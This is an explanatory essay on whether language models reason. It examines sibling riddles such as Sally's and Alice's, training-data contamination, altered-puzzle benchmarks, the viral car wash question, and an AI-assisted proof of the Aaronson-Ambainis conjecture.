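Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that a correct output does not show what process produced it. They regard brittleness and sensitivity to prompt wording as central weaknesses. But they are arguing against claims of general intelligence, and a system could reason about some things without being generally intelligent. They also play down AI's mathematical results as proofs of isolated problems, a description that is out of date because AI solved famous open problems later in 2026.

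The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a related objection in the comments on Daily Nous. A look-up table with a stored answer for every possible question could give all the right answers without being intelligent. Maudlin argues that how a system produces its answers therefore matters, and that the same behaviour can be good evidence of intelligence in a person but poor evidence in a computer.

If we discount a model's successes because it is so unlike a person, we need to be equally cautious about its failures. An adult who repeatedly failed to count Sally's sisters would probably struggle with most other reasoning, but that inference depends on knowing how people work, so we can't assume it holds for a model.

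A look-up table would do well on the questions it contained and badly on new questions with the same logic. GPT-4's results on the Alice problem were near perfect with one set of numbers and near zero with another. That pattern is more informative than a single wrong answer about Sally because it looks more like what a look-up table would produce.

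## Does a right answer from a later model show reasoning?

Later models do much better on sibling riddles than the models of 2023, but their right answers are harder to interpret because the Sally riddle is now famous. By the end of 2023 its solution was on many web pages, including the LLMonitor table. Developers train new models on text from the web, so a later model's training text may include the riddle and its answer many times. Researchers call it contamination when a model's training text includes a test question or a close copy of it.

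### When models began to get it right

Few people have published repeated, dated runs of the riddle, so it is hard to say when models began to solve it reliably. GPT-4 sometimes solved it in September 2023 and still failed it in Hinton's interview in May 2025. Lingo and colleagues tested models in September 2024, and o1-preview averaged 77% on the plain questions and GPT-4o 47%, but those averages cover the whole question set, not just the riddle.

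A similar question gives a clearer comparison. In a 2025 thread on the Julia programming language forum, *Julia has two sisters... AI "reasoning". Something to laugh about today*, users asked chatbots how many sisters Martin has if his sister Julia has two sisters and one brother. The answer is three. One user reported that GPT-4o consistently got it wrong and that o3-mini, a reasoning model OpenAI released in January 2025, consistently got it right. Others posted right answers from DeepSeek's models and Grok 3. Someone also posted a right answer from GPT-4o, so it did not fail as consistently as the first user reported.

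Small reasoning models could still fail. In SQLServerCentral's *AIs Struggle with Family*, a blogger ran a very small version of DeepSeek-R1 locally and told it that Alice has five brothers and three sisters. The model worked out that there were at least four girls, which is the number of sisters each brother has. It then divided the nine children by the five brothers, got a fraction, and concluded that the answer could not be determined.

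Nobody appears to have published a dated run of the exact Sally riddle on any 2026 model. The closest test is Machines Do It Better's *Same Questions. New Models. Mixed Results* (2026), which put 14 other easy questions to eight OpenAI models, five times each, on 2 January 2026. GPT-5 got everything right. The newer GPT-5.2 failed a riddle in which Albert's father has a brother called Donald, whose three nephews are Huey, Dewey and one other. The third nephew is Albert, but anyone who knows the Donald Duck comics will be tempted to say Louie.

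This evidence suggests that the stronger reasoning models could usually answer such questions by early 2025, while faster chat models were still unreliable that spring. The leading models of late 2026 very probably solve the original riddle, but that is an inference from their other abilities.

### Two replies from the same model

The UCSF NeuroAI Lab published two transcripts in May 2025 in which a small change to the conversation changed GPT-4o's answer. In the first, the user greeted the voice model and asked how it was going before posing the riddle, and the model said that Sally has two sisters. In the second, the user went straight to the riddle, and the model said she has one.

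The replies also differ in where they put the answer. The wrong one opened with "Sally has two sisters" and then gave an explanation that contradicts it. The right one restated the riddle, noted that Sally was one of the two sisters, and finished with "So, Sally has one sister."

The order matters because a language model writes from beginning to end and does not go back to correct what it has written. In the first reply, the model gave its answer before its working, so the working could contradict the answer but not change it. In the second, the model had already written that Sally was one of the two sisters, and it predicted the number from text that included that statement.

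Two transcripts can't show that the greeting caused the difference. The user also said "have" in one version and "has" in the other, and the model might have given different answers to identical prompts. Putting the number first doesn't always lead to a mistake either, since the four right answers that a Hacker News user posted in 2023 all began with it. But a model that answers first has to get the number right without any written working. The lab noted that reasoning models, which write their working first, take too long to answer, which is a drawback in a spoken conversation.

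### What would explain a right answer?

A later model might get the riddle right because it has seen the answer, because it has become better at problems in general, or because it writes out its working first. These explanations make different predictions about variants:

| Explanation | New numbers | Same logic in a new setting | No working allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Wrong if the model learned only the answer, right if it learned the method | Often wrong | Original riddle still right |
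| Better general ability | Right | Right | Mostly right |
| Working written first | Mostly right | Mostly right | Often wrong |

If each of Sally's brothers has five sisters instead of two, the answer becomes four, and a model that has only memorised "one" will get it wrong. A model that has learned to subtract one from the second number will get it right, and will probably handle new names too. A tester could detect this method by keeping the original family and asking how many sisters Tom, one of the brothers, has. The answer is two, but the shortcut gives one.

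A model could answer correctly by partly remembering the solution and working out the rest, as a person who has seen the riddle before might. It is therefore useful to compare how well the model does on familiar and unfamiliar problems.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the Alice problem

Nezhurina and colleagues could look for contamination because they knew when their problem had become public. They released the Alice problem in May 2024, and Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June. The new model's correct response rate was close to 1 on all four variants, which had not happened with any earlier model. It also did well when the researchers replaced Alice with Bob.

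They then tried a version they had not published before Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out. It features a sister and brother, Alice and Bob, and the solver still has to add one to a number given in the problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores fell sharply.

The researchers tested whether contamination could produce this pattern by deliberately contaminating a model. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model that almost always failed the Alice problem, by training it further on the four Alice variants mixed with general instruction-following data. Afterwards the model scored close to 1 on most of those variants and did well on the Bob version, but it still did poorly on the version with both children.

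Contamination could explain what the researchers saw in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but this hasn't been confirmed. Anthropic does not publish its training data, and the researchers offer contamination as a hypothesis. There was also little time for the problem to enter the training data, since developers usually gather most of a model's training text months before release. Other sibling riddles, including Sally's, had been online for much longer and may have helped the model.

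It is also possible that nothing leaked, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a better but still erratic solver that happened to do well on the published version. GPT-4's results had varied just as widely between variants of the Alice problem, so a model can do well on one version and badly on another without having seen either. On either explanation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's near-perfect score on the Alice problem was a poor guide to how it would do on the next problem of the same kind.

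### Reasoning models and a problem about friends

Nezhurina and colleagues left both the original problem and the version with Alice and Bob out of their tests of reasoning models, in case the models had been trained on them. One replacement, AIW Friends, uses male and female friends instead of brothers and sisters, but the answer is still one more than a number in the problem. The table compares scores on six variants of AIW Friends with scores on MATH-500, a set of much harder school competition problems.

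| Model | Released | MATH-500 | AIW Friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | February 2025 | 0.890 | 0.698 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 0.973 | 0.588 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Llama-70B | January 2025 | 0.945 | 0.537 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 0.900 | 0.529 |
| OpenThoughts3-7B | June 2025 | 0.900 | 0.070 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | January 2025 | 0.943 | 0.003 |

DeepSeek-R1 was the best known of these. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it on 20 January 2025, and the newsletter Understanding AI judged it about as good as Google's latest reasoning model. Yet R1 got roughly four in ten of these trials wrong. The "distilled" models are smaller ones trained on the written reasoning of a larger reasoning model.

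DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B had the lowest score, with about 0.3% of its answers correct, although it solved 94% of the competition problems. A much smaller distilled model, with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), was right 10.7% of the time. The larger model was probably not just worse at reasoning, so it may have been making one particular mistake nearly every time. Whatever the cause, its long written working rarely led to the right answer.

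Even so, the results give some support to the idea that training models to write out their working helps. DeepSeek built R1 from an ordinary language model, DeepSeek-V3, and R1 did far better than V3 on these problems. The highest score in the table went to s1.1-32B, which was trained on a small amount of written reasoning that had nothing to do with Alice, so contamination with the Alice problem is a poor explanation for its score.

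OpenAI's o1-preview, from September 2024, and o3-mini did better still. Both averaged above 0.7 over AIW Friends and two harder problems, one about cousins and one about colleagues, and their scores varied little between variants. The largest ordinary language models averaged well below 0.2. Better reasoning would produce this pattern, but Nezhurina and colleagues caution that they cannot rule out contamination in models whose training data are secret.

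*OpenThoughts* (2025), a study of how to train reasoning models, also found that distilled models' scores varied widely between AIW Friends variants. All the models in these experiments are now at least a year and a half old. No AIW Friends scores seem to have been published for the leading models of 2026, so the closest recent evidence comes from other puzzles.

### When remembering the riddle makes things worse

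If a model has memorised a puzzle, it should get the answer wrong when a small change to the puzzle alters that answer. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025), by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind and Princeton, makes such changes to 97 well-known puzzles, making each one trivial.

One of the original puzzles has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. They can never all end up the same colour, and proving it takes some thought. Malek and colleagues changed the 13 to 15, so each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one, which leaves them all maroon. The models did well on the hard originals but tended to fail the easy versions, often by reusing steps from the famous solution.

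The researchers also rewrote 64 of the easy puzzles in new settings. The chameleons, for instance, became football fans who change teams. Every model, including reasoning models such as o1 and o3, did better on these than on the easy puzzles that resembled the originals. The models were therefore more capable than their scores on the lookalikes suggested, and their memory of the famous originals had lowered those scores.

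Reasoning models still have an advantage on puzzles of this sort. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested models on 149 puzzles based on familiar ones and found that o3 solved 60% and GPT-4o 30%. There were 48 puzzles that only o3 solved and 3 that only GPT-4o solved. The comparison can't isolate the effect of written working, because o3 and GPT-4o differ in other ways.

The most direct recent test of memory is *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026), which took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because his horse is named Friday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, simply because three days have passed.

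Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on versions altered to remove the trick. A hundred adults scored 50.5% on the real riddles and 80.5% on the altered ones. People and models were about equally accurate overall, but people tended to miss the trick in the real riddles, while models looked for one in the altered versions.

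Fascendini and colleagues also gave each model the first 40% of every real riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The more closely a model reproduced a riddle, the more likely it was to answer it correctly, and the less likely it was to answer the altered version correctly. Greater general ability would explain the better answers to the real riddles but not the worse answers to the altered ones.

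The averages are limited evidence for two reasons. First, the researchers ran every model without its thinking mode and asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation, which left little room for working. Second, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 91% of the time across both kinds of question and usually answered correctly when the trick had been removed, so at least one 2026 model could tell most of the altered riddles from the famous ones without lengthy working.

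### The car wash question

In early 2026 another easy question went viral. Users asked chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away to get their car washed. Many recommended walking, which leaves the car at home. According to IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, sceptics took the answers as proof that AI is not intelligent, while AI's defenders blamed the question for being unclear. People had argued about the Sally riddle in much the same way.

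IBM scientist Chris Hay told IBM that the failures came mostly from smaller models or from models with "thinking" switched off. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tested a related idea on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 20 trials of each prompt. The model was wrong every time when it was given only the question. It was right 85% of the time when the prompt made it describe the situation and state its task before recommending anything. Telling it about the user's car and where it was parked raised the score to only 30%.

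The improvement depended on the rest of the prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up on Claude Sonnet 4.6, found that the same instructions produced 100 right answers out of 100 on their own, but 0 out of 20 and 6 out of 20 inside two longer prompts of the kind companies use in their products. As with GPT-4o and the greeting, text unrelated to the problem seems to have affected the answer, and here there were enough trials to make chance an unlikely explanation.

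The car wash question soon raised the same doubt as the Sally riddle. Marina Danilevsky, another IBM scientist, said, "Because it's on Reddit, you can't use those examples anymore," and added that it had "been learned". This is plausible, but she was not reporting a test. In July, *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) still gave examples of Gemini and DeepSeek telling the user to walk, though those answers may have been several months old.

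Wu and colleagues also wrote 1,145 new questions in which a plan, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, cannot work for some everyday reason, and added numbers to tempt the model into calculating. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8% of them. GPT-5.5 managed 45.5%, and eight models stayed below 30%. The researchers had selected questions that made a strong reasoning model fail, so these figures don't show how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use. But plenty of questions like the car wash one still fooled models in mid-2026, whether or not the original did.

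Most of the models had the knowledge they needed. In many cases a model identified the problem but went along with the plan anyway. When Wu and colleagues asked about the underlying fact in such cases without the surrounding task, the models usually answered correctly. The Alice study's control questions had given a similar result two years earlier.

### A proof with no answer to copy

All these failures involve particular models and particular kinds of question. The viral claim that language models cannot reason was much broader, so one clear case of reasoning is enough to refute it. That case should be a model solving a problem whose solution could not have been in the training text.

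In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in the theory of quantum computing. Its research system, which ran on an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026). Roughly, the theorem implies that, for most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer a yes-or-no question about the data with exponentially fewer looks at it than an ordinary computer needs.

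Scott Aaronson, one of the two computer scientists the conjecture is named after, reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that the proof has been certified by Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. He said human experts have also gone through the proof and understood it.

Contamination cannot explain this result as it might explain a right answer about Sally, because nobody had a proof for the model to memorise. The model will have learned many of the techniques from existing papers, as mathematicians do. It could not have succeeded by a lucky guess, as it might on a yes-or-no question. It had to produce a long argument in which every step was valid, which takes reasoning in any ordinary sense of the word.

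The proof doesn't show that the chatbots of 2023 were reasoning when they answered the riddle, or that a model that answers "one" today has worked it out. The system that produced the proof had days to work on a single problem, whereas a chatbot usually answers the riddle in seconds and may have seen it before.
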